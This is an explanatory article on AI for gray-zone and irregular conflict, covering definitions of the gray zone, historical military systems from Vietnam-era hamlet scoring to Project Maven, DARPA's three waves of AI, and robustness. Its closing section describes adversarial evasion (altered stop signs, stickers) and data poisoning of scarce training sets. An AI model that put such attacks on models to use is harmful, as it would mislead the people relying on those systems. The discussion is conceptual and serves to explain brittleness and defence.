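# Robust and context-aware AI for gray-zone and irregular conflict

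## What gray-zone and irregular conflict are

Gray-zone conflict is competition between states or other actors that is more hostile than normal peacetime rivalry but stays below open war. Irregular warfare is a struggle for influence over a population or a state by indirect means, often through proxies (armed groups or other parties acting for a sponsor). The two overlap, and both rely heavily on acts whose author or purpose is unclear, such as deploying soldiers without insignia, using fishing boats for purposes other than fishing, cutting an undersea cable, or spreading a rumor with no evident source. Military organizations, including the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), have funded artificial intelligence (AI) systems meant to help people work out who is behind such acts and what those actors want and believe. How much these systems can help depends a good deal on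 the nature of the conflict, and specialists do not even agree on what to call it.

### The gray zone

The best-known definition of the gray zone comes from a September 2015 white paper by US Special Operations Command, which oversees America's special forces. The command defined gray zone challenges as competition, between or inside states and other groups, that belongs to neither half of "the traditional war and peace duality" (quoted in Maxwell, 2015, *Defining the Gray Zone Challenge*). It added that these challenges involve doubt about the nature of the conflict, the parties to it, or which policies and laws apply.

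Stoker and Whiteside (2020), in *Blurred Lines*, found the phrase "gray zone" in a 1995 article on international law. Japanese defense planners used it in 2010 for disputes over territory, sovereignty and economic interests that stop short of war. It became common in Washington only after General Joseph Votel, then head of Special Operations Command, spoke to Congress in 2015 about conflicts outside the usual categories of peace and war.

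In *Gray Zone Conflicts, Challenges, and Opportunities*, a later study for the same command, Bragg (2017) tried to define the gray zone's boundaries. The lower boundary is where an actor goes beyond ordinary competition, typically by breaking international norms. The upper boundary is open warfare, which an actor usually enters by using significant force that others can trace to it. So the same use of force can count as gray or as war depending on whether anyone can show who was responsible. Bragg also concluded that one cannot identify an act as gray from any single condition without considering the actor and the wider strategic setting.

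Intent is also part of the definition. Hal Brands's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016) describes coercive and aggressive activity that is deliberately designed to stay below the threshold of conventional conflict. For example, a collision between two boats in disputed water is a gray-zone act if a helmsman had orders to ram but an accident if he misjudged the current, and a photograph of the collision may look the same either way.

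According to *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (Maass, 2025), an aggressor stays below the threshold by using unconventional means (propaganda, sabotage, cyberattacks, proxies), methods chosen to avoid blame, and ends too limited to threaten a rival's core interests. International law unintentionally helps the aggressor. The treaty of the International Criminal Court defines an act of aggression as a use of armed force, so a state that undermines a neighbor's sovereignty without armed force has not, in law, committed aggression. The defender must either accept a small loss or risk a war over it. An aggressor can repeat the maneuver to accumulate small gains, a practice strategists call salami tactics.

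### Irregular and hybrid warfare

American definitions of irregular warfare differ on whether it has to be violent. In 2008 the US military defined it as "a violent struggle" in which states and other groups compete for legitimacy and influence with a population, a definition that fitted the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Critics later complained, as Jonathan Schroden recounts in *The Pentagon Just Issued New Guidance on Irregular Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), that this wording left out non-violent work such as information operations. It also seemed to rule out irregular warfare as a tool of rivalry between states, though states used it that way during the Cold War.

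In December 2023, Congress adopted nearly the opposite definition. For the purposes of the U.S. Code's *Support of special operations for irregular warfare*, irregular warfare means Defense Department "activities not involving armed conflict" that support American policy and military objectives and that the department conducts with and through other forces, groups and individuals. The statute therefore excludes campaigns that amount to armed conflict, whereas the 2008 wording excludes campaigns without violence. The statute's narrow purpose explains some of the difference. It lets the Pentagon spend up to $20 million a year on foreign partners of American special forces, and the definition helps settle who may act. When Congress first granted this power, for 2018, senators justified it by citing rivals who work below the threshold of armed conflict, as the Federation of American Scientists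 reported in *Pentagon Moves to Support War in the "Grey Zone"* (2018).

The Pentagon's current definition covers both. The Department of Defense instruction *Irregular Warfare* (2025) defines irregular warfare as a form of warfare in which states and non-state actors campaign to assure or coerce others through "indirect, non-attributable, or asymmetric activities". Indirect activities go through intermediaries. Non-attributable ones conceal their source or sponsor. Asymmetric ones are those a much weaker party falls back on, such as terrorism or disinformation, though a stronger party may choose them when the drawbacks of a direct approach are too great. Schroden reasonably asks what so broad a definition excludes, and notes that some activities on the Pentagon's list, such as counterinsurgency in Iraq, were hardly non-attributable.

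Hybrid warfare combines conventional military operations with irregular methods in one campaign. Mazarr (2015), in *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order*, gives Lebanon in 2006 as an example and counts such campaigns as war, outside the gray zone. Chambers (2016), in *Countering Gray Zone Hybrid Threats*, instead separates hybrid threats in open warfare from those in the gray zone, where the attacker needs to stay ambiguous. He uses eastern Ukraine as his case.

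"Gray zone" describes how hostile a contest is, "irregular" describes the methods, and "hybrid" describes a mixture of methods. An insurgency that storms cities is irregular but far too violent to be in the gray zone. A government that openly blocks a neighbor's exports to force a change of policy may be in the gray zone without any irregular warfare. Secret support for a small armed group across a border can be both gray-zone and irregular.

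### Crimea and the maritime militia

At the end of February 2014, armed men in uniforms without insignia seized government buildings in Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula in the Black Sea, and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Journalists called them "little green men". President Vladimir Putin denied in early March that they were Russian soldiers. Russia annexed the peninsula later that month, and in April Putin acknowledged that Russian troops had taken part. The missing insignia mattered because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains, the Geneva Conventions treat a fixed sign recognizable at a distance as one of the marks of a regular force. When RAND, an American research institute, posted Mazarr's commentary in December 2015, the caption under a photograph taken on March 5, 2014 still described the men as "believed to be Russian servicemen".

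China's maritime militia creates a different kind of doubt. Its crews wear no military uniform and many also fish, so vessels under state direction mix with ordinary fishing boats. The militia holds positions in waters that China claims, harasses other countries' boats and crowds around disputed reefs. In March 2021 about 220 Chinese vessels anchored in the South China Sea near Whitsun Reef, which the Philippines also claims, and China said they were sheltering from rough weather.

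In Crimea it was unclear whose soldiers these were, while at Whitsun Reef the boats were visibly Chinese but it was unclear whether the crews were sheltering, fishing or following orders. According to Bragg, the cases also differ legally, because the militia mostly strains international norms without clearly breaking the law, whereas Russia broke both law and norms in Crimea and did so in a way meant to escape the penalties.

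### The dispute over the term

Critics have attacked the concept of the gray zone from the start. Elkus (2015), in *50 Shades of Gray*, objected that no useful category could cover Crimea, the South China Sea, the Syrian civil war and Boko Haram's terrorism in Nigeria. He also argued that the concept described nothing new. Cold War strategists had already written at length about limited war and compellence (forcing an opponent to do something by hurting him and threatening worse). Any state that knows its rival's threshold for fighting back can keep its provocations just below it, as Pakistan did for years by sponsoring insurgents against India.

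Stoker and Whiteside want to abandon the terms "gray zone" and "hybrid war." They argue that a state is at war if it is in armed conflict and otherwise at peace, however unpleasant that peace may be. Nazi Germany used subversion against Austria and Czechoslovakia without needing a new theory of conflict. They worry that officials who mistake rivalry for war will choose the wrong response, a mistake that could have led to a nuclear exchange during the Cold War.

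David Maxwell, who in 2015 urged Americans to learn to campaign in the gray zone, now argues that the term helps Beijing because it implies ambiguity where there is none and makes democratic governments hesitate. Small Wars Journal's *Stop Calling it Gray* (2026) summarizes his argument. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Stop Calling It the "Gray Zone"*, he proposes the description that Philippine officials increasingly use, "illegal, coercive, aggressive, and deceptive".

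Mazarr conceded to Elkus that the concept is muddled and the techniques are old, but only to a degree. He thinks there should be a name for a planned campaign that pursues specific and often ambitious goals, mostly with non-military tools, in small steps that stay under the thresholds that would trigger a war. Nuclear weapons and economic interdependence have made such campaigns more attractive, and cyberattacks and artificial islands have made them more effective. In a second reply, Mazarr wrote that he was trying to make sense of what America's rivals had recently done, not offering a new theory of war.

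The critics have the stronger argument about history, and the original definition was loose enough to cover almost anything. But planners face the same problem whatever it is called. A coast guard officer who sees 200 boats gathering at a reef has to decide, before anyone can prove why the boats are there, whether to send a ship, advise a protest or wait. Maxwell's point is strongest for a pattern that has gone on for years, where there is little doubt about the sponsor. It is weaker for one boat on one afternoon, and analysts would often want a machine's help at that level.

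### How a trained model works

Most AI systems relevant here are trained models. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input (a satellite image, a ship's track, a paragraph of text) into an output (a category, a score, more text). Developers don't write the function's rule by hand. They gather examples, called training data, and run a procedure that repeatedly compares the model's output on each example with the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In the simplest case, people supply the right answers as labels, such as whether a track came from a fishing boat or a militia vessel.

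A large language model is an AI system, trained on very large amounts of text, that can answer questions, reason in words and carry out tasks as an agent. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of a text, which needs no labels, and then train it further, for instance on examples of good answers. In both kinds of training, the model learns patterns from the training data, and its response to a new input depends on them.

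A model that sorts inputs usually gives each one a score, and its users choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. An alarm over something harmless is a false positive, and a real case that raises no alarm is a false negative. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also causes more false alarms.

Invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that 10,000 boats are at sea, that 100 of them belong to the militia, and that a model flags 90 percent of militia boats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It catches 90 militia boats and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent boats. The chance that a flagged boat really is militia is

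90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15 percent.

At a reef where 100 of the 200 boats present are militia, the same model flags 90 of them and only 5 innocent boats, so an alarm is right about 95 percent of the time. Only the share of militia boats in the surrounding traffic has changed, and without some estimate of that share, nobody can know how likely an alarm is to be right.

### Why this kind of conflict is hard for machines

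Training an AI model requires correct answers, but in the gray zone the most important one, the intent behind an act, is usually hidden. Cameras and radio receivers record only what a boat did. Bragg distinguishes gray-zone acts from ordinary competition partly by their link to a larger strategy, and warns that an act's relevance may become clear only afterward. The state responsible may not even have a settled intention. Mazarr compares gray-zone campaigns to reconnaissance missions by states that are probably unsure how far they will go.

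Comparable past cases are also few. Developers can collect millions of pictures of ships, but there has been only one seizure of Crimea, and other candidate cases differ from it in geography, politics and method. Experts disagree on how to label even the famous cases. Bragg mentions a continuing debate over whether Crimea was a gray-zone conflict, and Mazarr leaves open whether Russia's campaign in Ukraine was gray-zone or hybrid. A model trained on such labels would reproduce the labelers' opinions. A large language model has trained on a great deal of writing about Crimea, which gives it background that a ship classifier lacks, but all that writing describes one event.

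The opponent also has reasons to make the model fail. Militia boats often tie up side by side in rafts, which ordinary fishing boats have less reason to do. Once their commanders learn that analysts watch for rafts, they can order the crews to anchor apart. An aggressor can also plant false evidence or, as Maass notes, spread disinformation to obscure who is to blame. Garcia and Giordano (2026) argue in *Irregular Warfare, Part One* that synthetic text, audio and video let modestly funded groups run sophisticated influence operations and make the sponsors harder to identify. They expect AI to help the defending side too, by processing information about local populations faster than people can.

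The same act can mean different things in different places and years, and to different people in the same place. A Canadian defense publication (Government of Canada, 2023) notes that the same gray-zone events may be war for one party, peace for another, and something in between for a third. Special Operations Command's white paper had listed the fighting of 2015 as war for Ukraine. The difference can also be as ordinary as the weather at sea, where two hundred anchored boats mean little during a storm but a good deal more if they are still there after a week of calm.

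Finally, errors in either direction are harmful. Attribution means establishing who was responsible for an act, to a standard that others will accept. A government that accuses another wrongly may lose its credibility, harm people who did nothing, or start the escalation it hoped to prevent. But Bragg warns that inaction over low-level moves such as China's island building can, over time, create a "new reality". A navy that raises its alarm threshold to avoid sending patrols after fishermen will miss more of the militia. At the threshold in the example, the list would include 495 innocent crews.

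## Three waves of military AI and their use in irregular conflict

American forces have used computers to look for hidden enemies since the Vietnam War. DARPA sorts AI methods, including some it still hopes to develop, into three "waves": rules that people write by hand, statistical learning from examples, and systems that adapt to context. John Launchbury, then head of the agency's Information Innovation Office, explained the scheme in 2017 in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. While she was DARPA's director, Prabhakar presented the same three waves in a set of slides, *Powerful But Limited*, with the label "so far".

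### What each wave can do

In a first-wave system, experts write down what they know as rules, and the computer works out what follows from them in a particular case. Launchbury's example is tax software, for which lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules that a program can apply to one person's income. In the second wave, engineers train a statistical model on data, as they do for face recognition. Third-wave systems would build their own models of how some part of the world works and use them to interpret unfamiliar situations.

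Launchbury compared the waves on four abilities. Perceiving means taking in information from the outside world, such as an image or a voice. Learning means improving with data or experience. Abstracting means applying knowledge gained at one level to another, and reasoning means working from facts to a conclusion or a plan.

| Ability | First wave: hand-written knowledge | Second wave: statistical learning | Third wave: contextual adaptation, as hoped for in 2017 |
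|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Very little | Strong | Strong |
| Learning | None | Strong, given many examples | Strong, even from a few examples |
| Abstracting | None | Hardly any | Some |
| Reasoning | Strong within a narrow subject | Very little | Strong |

These ratings are judgments. Launchbury gave no test for any of the four capabilities, and the systems described in the last column mostly did not exist at the time.

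Launchbury's best evidence for the difference between the first two waves was two desert races for driverless cars. In 2004 no car got further than eight miles, partly because the vision software could not distinguish rocks from shadows. A year later five cars finished the course, after their builders turned to machine learning and probabilistic methods. But Launchbury also called second-wave systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". One image captioning system described a small child with a toothbrush as a boy holding a baseball bat. Another system correctly recognized a panda, but labeled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence after an engineer added a distortion that people could not see.

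Launchbury used handwriting to illustrate what a third-wave model was supposed to add. A second-wave system might need 50,000 or 100,000 examples to read handwritten digits well. In his alternative, the system has a model of how a hand moves to form each digit and needs only one or two examples of each. Given an unclear mark, it compares the movements that would produce a 4 with those that would produce a 9 and picks the better explanation. Applied to a boat loitering near a reef, the same approach would infer which plan by the crew best explains the boat's track. DARPA later tried something similar in COMPASS, a program for inferring an adversary's goals.

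### Scoring hamlets in Vietnam

In October 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the CIA for a way to measure progress in "pacification", the campaign to win the South Vietnamese countryside from the communist Viet Cong guerrillas. The agency came up with the Hamlet Evaluation System within a week, as Young recounts in *Computing War Narratives* (2017), and McNamara approved it immediately. Americans in Vietnam never agreed on whether pacification meant controlling the population or winning its loyalty.

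From 1967, American district advisers visited hamlets (small communities within villages), talked to the local chiefs and filled in a monthly worksheet grading each hamlet from A (most secure) to E (least secure). The system covered more than 12,000 hamlets and produced about 90,000 pages of data and reports a month. Nobody would call it AI today, but it worked like a first-wave system because people supplied the knowledge and a computer combined it.

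Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' grades did not always match conditions on the ground, so the government hired a consulting firm to design a version that calculated them. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the calculation from archived tapes and documents. Advisers now answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy. The program divided most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it started by treating the five grades as equally likely and then applied Bayes's rule:

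P(grade | answers) ∝ P(answer 1 | grade) × P(answer 2 | grade) × …

Each term on the right is the chance of getting that answer in a hamlet of that grade, and the program scaled the results so that the five probabilities added to 1. Suppose the question is whether guerrillas came at night, and the chance of a "yes" is 5 percent in an A hamlet, 10 percent in a B, 25 in a C, 50 in a D and 80 in an E. After a "yes", the probability of an E is 0.80 / 1.70, or 47 percent, and that of an A is 3 percent. With 5 points for an A and 1 for an E, the expected score is about 1.9, which rounds to 2, a D. The program then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade.

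For at least one group of questions, the chances came from a survey of military officers, whose answers varied widely. The designers threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. Multiplying the terms also treats each answer as a separate piece of evidence, so two questions about nearly the same thing count much of the same evidence twice.

Air Force planners used the overall grade as one factor in choosing where to bomb. Because of the rounding, a hamlet with 4.4999 points in a group of questions got a 4 and a hamlet with 4.5001 got a 5. Dell and Querubin used this as a natural experiment. Hamlets just below a cutoff were very similar to those just above it but more likely to be targets, so later differences between the two groups would reflect the bombing. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the probability that a village had a guerrilla squad by 27 percentage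 points, when the average probability was 38 percent. It lowered the probability that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. As a check, the economists looked at a 1969 trial in which the computer calculated grades that nobody sent to planners, and found no such effects.

The bombing therefore strengthened the insurgency. It also lowered a hamlet's next grade, which made more bombing likely. The grades did track large changes in security, but the program could not estimate how a strike would affect the hamlet it hit. Even a system that is fairly accurate about where the enemy is can help its users strengthen the enemy if it does not account for the effects of their strikes.

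The answers entered into the computer were another problem. One adviser told a congressional inquiry in 1969 that after he downgraded four hamlets, he received a barrage of cables from Saigon demanding an explanation, and that "it may be a long time in hell before I downgrade another hamlet". An earlier Army-commissioned review had found that only four of forty advisers leaned toward optimism, but its lead author was a prominent figure in the Pentagon's own counterinsurgency research. The calculated grades did not end the suspicion, and in 1972 a review committee questioned the sudden upgrading of long-term enemy strongholds.

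### Listening for trucks in Laos

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads through Laos. Laos was officially neutral, and the United States could not send in large numbers of ground troops to stop the trucks (National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, *Igloo White*). The Air Force instead dropped about 20,000 sensors along the trail (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Igloo White*, 2004). Most of them detected sound or ground vibrations. Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a center in Thailand, where two IBM computers matched each signal to the known position of its sensor. From a series of signals, analysts could work out a convoy's speed and direction and send aircraft, which sometimes arrived within five minutes.

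The hard part was telling trucks from everything else. Wind, thunder and animals, especially frogs, set off the vibration sensors. The North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail to cause false alarms and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool a sensor that detected human sweat and urine. They also built one or two miles of new road a day, and many routes had no sensors. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks came all the way down the trail without setting off an alarm.

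Estimates of how many trucks the bombers hit varied widely. The Air Force reported 20,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1970–71, more than the American embassy thought existed in all of North Vietnam. American intelligence agencies arbitrarily discounted pilots' claims by 75 percent. A later Air Force historian, Eduard Mark, found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks that North Vietnam imported, so the critics may have been too skeptical. But even a correct count would not show whether the campaign worked. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, concludes that the campaign did no more than inconvenience the enemy.

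The same kind of sensor did well in early 1968 at Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base, where even skeptical Marines praised it. One likely reason is that most of what moved around the base was hostile, so an alarm there was more likely to signal a real enemy.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA's largest investment in first-wave methods was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over a decade on AI and the computers to run it. To show the military what the research was for, DARPA chose three demonstrations: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage a battle. All three were meant mainly for a conventional war with the Soviet Union.

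The pilot's assistant and the naval system relied heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The interviews took a long time, and the programs did badly in cases the specialists had not thought of. The driverless vehicle could eventually follow a road, but shadows and changes in the light caused errors in its vision software, as they did in the cars of 2004. By the end of the 1980s, DARPA had moved much of its attention to faster computers. Around the same time, its researchers built DART, a scheduling program that the military used to plan the transport of troops and supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA later said that DART alone had repaid thirty years of investment in AI.

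Hand-written rules suit transport planning because planners know how much an aircraft can carry and don't have to account for deception. In irregular conflict, an expert would have to write rules for telling a farmer from a guerrilla who also farms, and the guerrilla could change his habits once he guessed the rules.

### Task Force 714

Task Force 714, the American special operations force that hunted al-Qaeda's network in Iraq, carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006. These figures come from the Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, by security scholar Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command. Very little of the increase, which advocates of military AI often cite, came from AI in the modern sense.

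Most of the change was in how people worked. The task force's commander, General Stanley McChrystal, brought in staff from the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies that had been reluctant to share information. He persuaded them to share by giving them access to what his own teams had collected. Junior officers were allowed to make decisions that had previously gone to senior commanders. The task force also flew in many more analysts.

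The other part was data handling. Raiding teams brought back phones, hard drives and documents, and drones supplied video. Analysts put this material into large shared databases so that they could search all of them at once for a person or a phone number. Their software was "rudimentary but powerful", and they also used spreadsheets. They worked in a six-step cycle, in which material from one house could lead a team straight to the next. The steps were to find a suspect, fix the location, "finish" by capturing or killing the suspect, exploit whatever the team seized, analyze it for information about the network, and disseminate the results.

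No account of the task force describes a trained model choosing targets or recognizing suspects. Still, Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Special Operations Command Employs AI and Machine Learning to Improve Operations* (2020) attributes the task force's increase from 20 to 300 raids a month to Project Maven, which began more than ten years after that increase. Defense One's *AI Is Reshaping the US Approach to Gray-Zone Ops*, which covered the same public discussion, correctly reports that the task force's experience with data later shaped how special operations forces used AI. Breaking Defense's *AI In The Grey Zone* also notes that the command adopted databases and analytics before AI.

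It is also hard to tell how much the raids achieved. Shultz (2018) reports in *The Irreducible Minimum* that violent incidents in Iraq kept rising after the task force reached 300 raids a month. They went from about 1,400 a week in September 2006 to nearly 1,800 in the summer of 2007, then fell below 200 by the end of 2009. In the meantime, the United States sent 30,000 more troops and changed its strategy, and many Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda. Shultz believes the raids badly damaged the network, but his evidence comes largely from the task force's own commanders. McChrystal himself said there was no finite set of targets to measure progress against. The number of raids also doesn't show how many teams went to the wrong house.

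### Project Maven

Project Maven brought second-wave AI into these operations. In 2016 a senior Pentagon official visiting Baghdad learned that nobody was analyzing the video from the smaller drones. By 2017 US Central Command was collecting roughly 700,000 hours of drone video a year, far more than its analysts could watch. In the spring of 2017 the Pentagon set up a team to automate some of the analysis with commercial image recognition, and it gave special operations units the first versions of the software to try.

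The software drew boxes around vehicles, buildings and people in the video. At first it was right only about half the time, and it had trouble telling men, women and children apart. Getting training data was slow because engineers mailed hard drives to military units, which filled them with video and sent them back to Florida, where people sorted and labeled the video before anyone could train a model on it. The Modern War Institute account describes great improvement after 2018, but it gives no later accuracy figure to compare with the original 50 percent, and Clarke's command was both the employer of the account's co-author and Maven's first customer.

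The project also led to a dispute in the technology industry over military work. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing their company's involvement, and Google let the contract lapse. The data company Palantir later became a leading contractor for Maven.

Among the first users, operators watching a suspect wanted to know whether the people around him were fighters or bystanders. They also wanted help learning the normal routine of a place, and warnings about activity just outside the picture. A system that finds people in a video can't distinguish fighters from bystanders, because a guard and a cousin may look the same. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, described a similar need in the South China Sea in 2020. In the Defense One article, he says that a commander dealing with a suspicious fishing boat needs to know who is aboard, what port they came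 from and what they do from day to day.

In *AI and Irregular Warfare*, Egel, Robinson and colleagues (2019) argued that AI would change irregular warfare only gradually over the following decade. They expected machines to search more material faster, while human analysts would still decide what it meant. Data from remote or poorly governed areas is often scarce, and an enemy can corrupt it. They warned that relying too much on AI in such places might make it harder to notice patterns in how people behave.

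### AI Next and ANSR

In September 2018, DARPA announced a campaign called AI Next to move beyond the second wave (DARPA, 2018). The agency promised more than $2 billion over several years for new and existing programs. More than 20 programs were trying to advance AI itself, and over 60 others used it in some way. Steven Walker, the agency's director, said he wanted to turn computers from specialized tools into problem-solving partners that could recognize and adapt to unfamiliar situations.

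DARPA's announcement suggested two goals that were specific enough to check, vetting people for security clearances in a week and approving software for military use in a day. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, the agency's later summary, lists both tasks without the deadlines and marks the campaign as complete without explaining how far either task got. The summary does report one technical result, analog hardware that ran AI algorithms 1,000 times faster than the best digital processors and with 1,000 times the power efficiency. Individual programs on robustness and on context had their own findings. DARPA never specified how to judge whether it had met its larger promise of turning computers into partners.

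In May 2022 DARPA asked for proposals for Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). A neuro-symbolic system combines a trained neural network with explicit facts and rules. For example, the network might identify a suspicious boat in an image as a trawler with its nets stowed. The system could then apply a rule that a boat that stays on a fishing ground for a week with its nets stowed is probably not fishing. It would alert an analyst and show which rule it had applied.

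"Assured" means there is evidence the system will stay within set limits. Engineers can sometimes prove that a set of rules will never lead to a forbidden action, but such a proof is very difficult for a neural network alone. When the rules rely on a network's description of a scene, the proof holds only if that description is correct. If the network mistakes an anchored ferry for a trawler, sound reasoning will still produce a wrong alert.

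*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) quotes the concession in DARPA's call for proposals for ANSR that "high levels of autonomy remain elusive". DARPA intended the program for surveillance, logistics, planning and command, and hoped it would speed up missions and reduce mental strain on soldiers. ANSR's published results have been mostly academic papers and tests in simulation. These can show that the combination works when researchers control the setting, but not that it would work in a harbor where someone is trying to mislead the sensors.

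### Where language models fit

Large language models do not fit neatly into any of the three waves. They learn statistical patterns from data, as second-wave systems do, but they can do several things that DARPA expected only from the third wave. They can hold a conversation, give reasons for their answers, and often perform a new task after seeing two or three examples. In 2018 Walker said that training would have to cover every eventuality and that this was "ultimately impossible". Developers largely got around this problem by training models on so much text, with so much computing power, that the models could handle many tasks nobody had prepared them for.

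The low rating for second-wave reasoning is also out of date. As of late 2026, the strongest models can work through long software tasks on their own and prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

A model can write such proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer tests every step against fixed logical rules. A second-wave system then finds the proof, and something much like a first-wave system confirms it. Launchbury had said that the first two waves would have to come together, and in mathematics they have. In irregular conflict, however, no program can check a claim about what a boat's crew has orders to do. An analyst can test parts of the claim, such as the boat's home port, but may never get a definite answer on the rest.

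The models are also less dependable on tasks without a clear right answer, such as deciding which of many findings matters most. Making those decisions is a large part of an intelligence analyst's job.

Parts of the third wave have not arrived. Launchbury hoped for systems that would learn from very little data, but language models needed far more training data than earlier systems before they could pick up a task from a few examples. He also wanted systems that could explain their answers, such as identifying a cat by its ears, paws and fur. A language model will readily produce such an explanation, but the explanation may not describe the calculation that led to the answer.

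The biggest change for irregular conflict since 2019 is probably in what AI can do with language. Egel and colleagues thought in 2019 that Russian disinformation needed considerable human expertise to seem authentic, even with AI's help. Language models have reduced that need, and Garcia and Giordano's warning about cheap influence operations depends on this change. The shortage of data on how particular adversaries and populations behave is harder to fix by scaling, since much of the information was never written down.

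### Objections to the three-waves scheme

The three-wave scheme oversimplifies the history of AI. DARPA dates its part in the second wave to the 1990s, but Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from examples, in 1958, with US Navy funding and years before the first expert systems. Prabhakar's slides put AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, in the second wave, although it combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, a method rooted in older game-playing programs. The Hamlet Evaluation System doesn't fit the scheme either. Its designers set its numbers by hand, as in the first wave, but it calculated with probabilities, whereas the slides describe first-wave systems as poor at handling uncertainty.

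Launchbury insisted that first-wave methods were still useful and pointed to their recent success in finding security flaws in software. His three-wave scheme works reasonably well as an introduction to what different methods are good at. It is less reliable as a forecast, because it suggests that overcoming each wave's weaknesses requires a new kind of system, while language models overcame several second-wave weaknesses by using second-wave methods at a larger scale.

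Widder and colleagues have a more political objection. They collected 7,187 Defense Department documents inviting research proposals between 2007 and 2023, and read selected series closely. They repeatedly found what they call the "one small problem" caveat, in which the Department praises a method, admits that it does not yet work under realistic conditions, and offers money to fix the problem. In a 2021 call, for example, the Department praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at games such as chess and Go, but doubted whether it would work on practical problems. On this view, each weakness is treated as a reason to spend more rather than as evidence against the overall project.

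Some aims recur. In 2010 DARPA wanted a smart camera that would recognize actions, detect unusual events and infer what it had not observed. For example, if a man carried a box into a building and came out without it, the camera should infer that the box was still inside. In 2022 the agency asked for a system with many of the same abilities, this time to work alongside a human analyst.

The best reply is that research agencies exist to fund work on unsolved problems, so an honest call for proposals has to explain what is still missing. Sometimes the funded research solves the problem, as it did between the desert races of 2004 and 2005. Widder and colleagues also found evidence of real doubt in calls from 2017 and 2018. Some cited the "crippling fragility" of deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and several excluded it from funding entirely. An agency that only wanted excuses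 to spend would hardly have rejected the most fashionable method in the field. Funding calls also record what officials hoped to buy, so they cannot show how often the research succeeded.

That reply is convincing for programs with a test they can fail, such as whether a car finishes the course. It is weaker for AI Next, whose clearest targets disappeared from DARPA's description before the campaign ended. It also doesn't address the moral criticism. Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic research" lets academics avoid thinking about what their work is for, even when the call for proposals mentions artillery targeting. Better results would not answer this objection, since a method that works is more likely to end up in a weapon.

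## Why AI systems break and how they are made robust

An AI system is brittle if its performance drops sharply when conditions differ from those its developers built or trained it for. For example, a driverless car that finishes one desert course may fail on the next, and a detector that did well on last year's boats may miss this year's. Robustness is the degree to which performance holds up under changed conditions or deliberate interference. Robustness is especially hard to achieve in gray-zone conflict because the people being observed can change the conditions on purpose.

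### Average error and worst-case error

Let f be a model, x an input such as a photograph of a boat, and y the right answer. Let the loss be 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then

average error = E[ loss(f(x), y) ],

where E means the average over the inputs the system meets. To define worst-case error, one first has to decide which changes to an input are allowed. They have to leave the right answer as it was, so that a militia boat is still a militia boat afterward. If A(x) is the set of all allowed versions of x, including the original, then

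worst-case error = E[ max over x′ in A(x) of loss(f(x′), y) ].

A model gets credit for a boat only if it is right about every allowed version of that boat.

Suppose a detector is right about 95 of 100 photographs of boats, and the allowed changes are repainting the hull in any color. If 35 of those 95 boats could each be repainted in a color that fools it, its average error is 5 percent and its worst-case error is 40 percent. The detector is brittle to repainting. Testing whether it is also brittle to fog would require a different set A(x).

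A claim that a system is robust means little unless it specifies which changes the system is meant to withstand. Too small a set of changes makes the system look more robust than it is, but no system can withstand every possible change. For example, if a militia crew really fishes and behaves in every way like a fishing crew, no detector can tell its track from a fisherman's. The detector may still have done some good, since a crew that has to fish convincingly has less time to crowd a reef.

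Average error is usually the better guide to harm from weather, because weather isn't aimed at a model's weak points. Worst-case error is a better guide to what a patient opponent could do by searching for those points, but it overstates the danger from an opponent who knows little about the model and gets only a few tries.

### Four causes of failure

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use, and it can happen without anyone intending it. The inputs can change, as when a detector trained on summer seas is used in winter. The share of militia boats in the traffic can also change. So can what a behavior indicates, for example if a new harbor fee leads ordinary fishermen to tie up together at sea.

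A model relies on accidental cues when it has learned something that accompanied the right answer in its training data but has no real connection to it. If most pictures of militia boats came from patrol aircraft and most pictures of fishing boats came from the shore, a model could score very well by learning the camera angle. Testing it on more pictures from the same two collections would not reveal the problem. Engineers can look for it by testing the model on pictures of both kinds of boat taken from both places.

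Deliberate deception takes two main forms. In evasion, an opponent alters the inputs to a trained model. DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a person would have read it easily. Matt Turek, a deputy director of one of DARPA's offices, has described a sticker that could make a model miss an object or misclassify a tank as a school bus. In data poisoning, the opponent puts misleading examples into the training data. This is a particular worry where examples are scarce, because five planted examples may do little among a million but make up a fifth of a set of 25.

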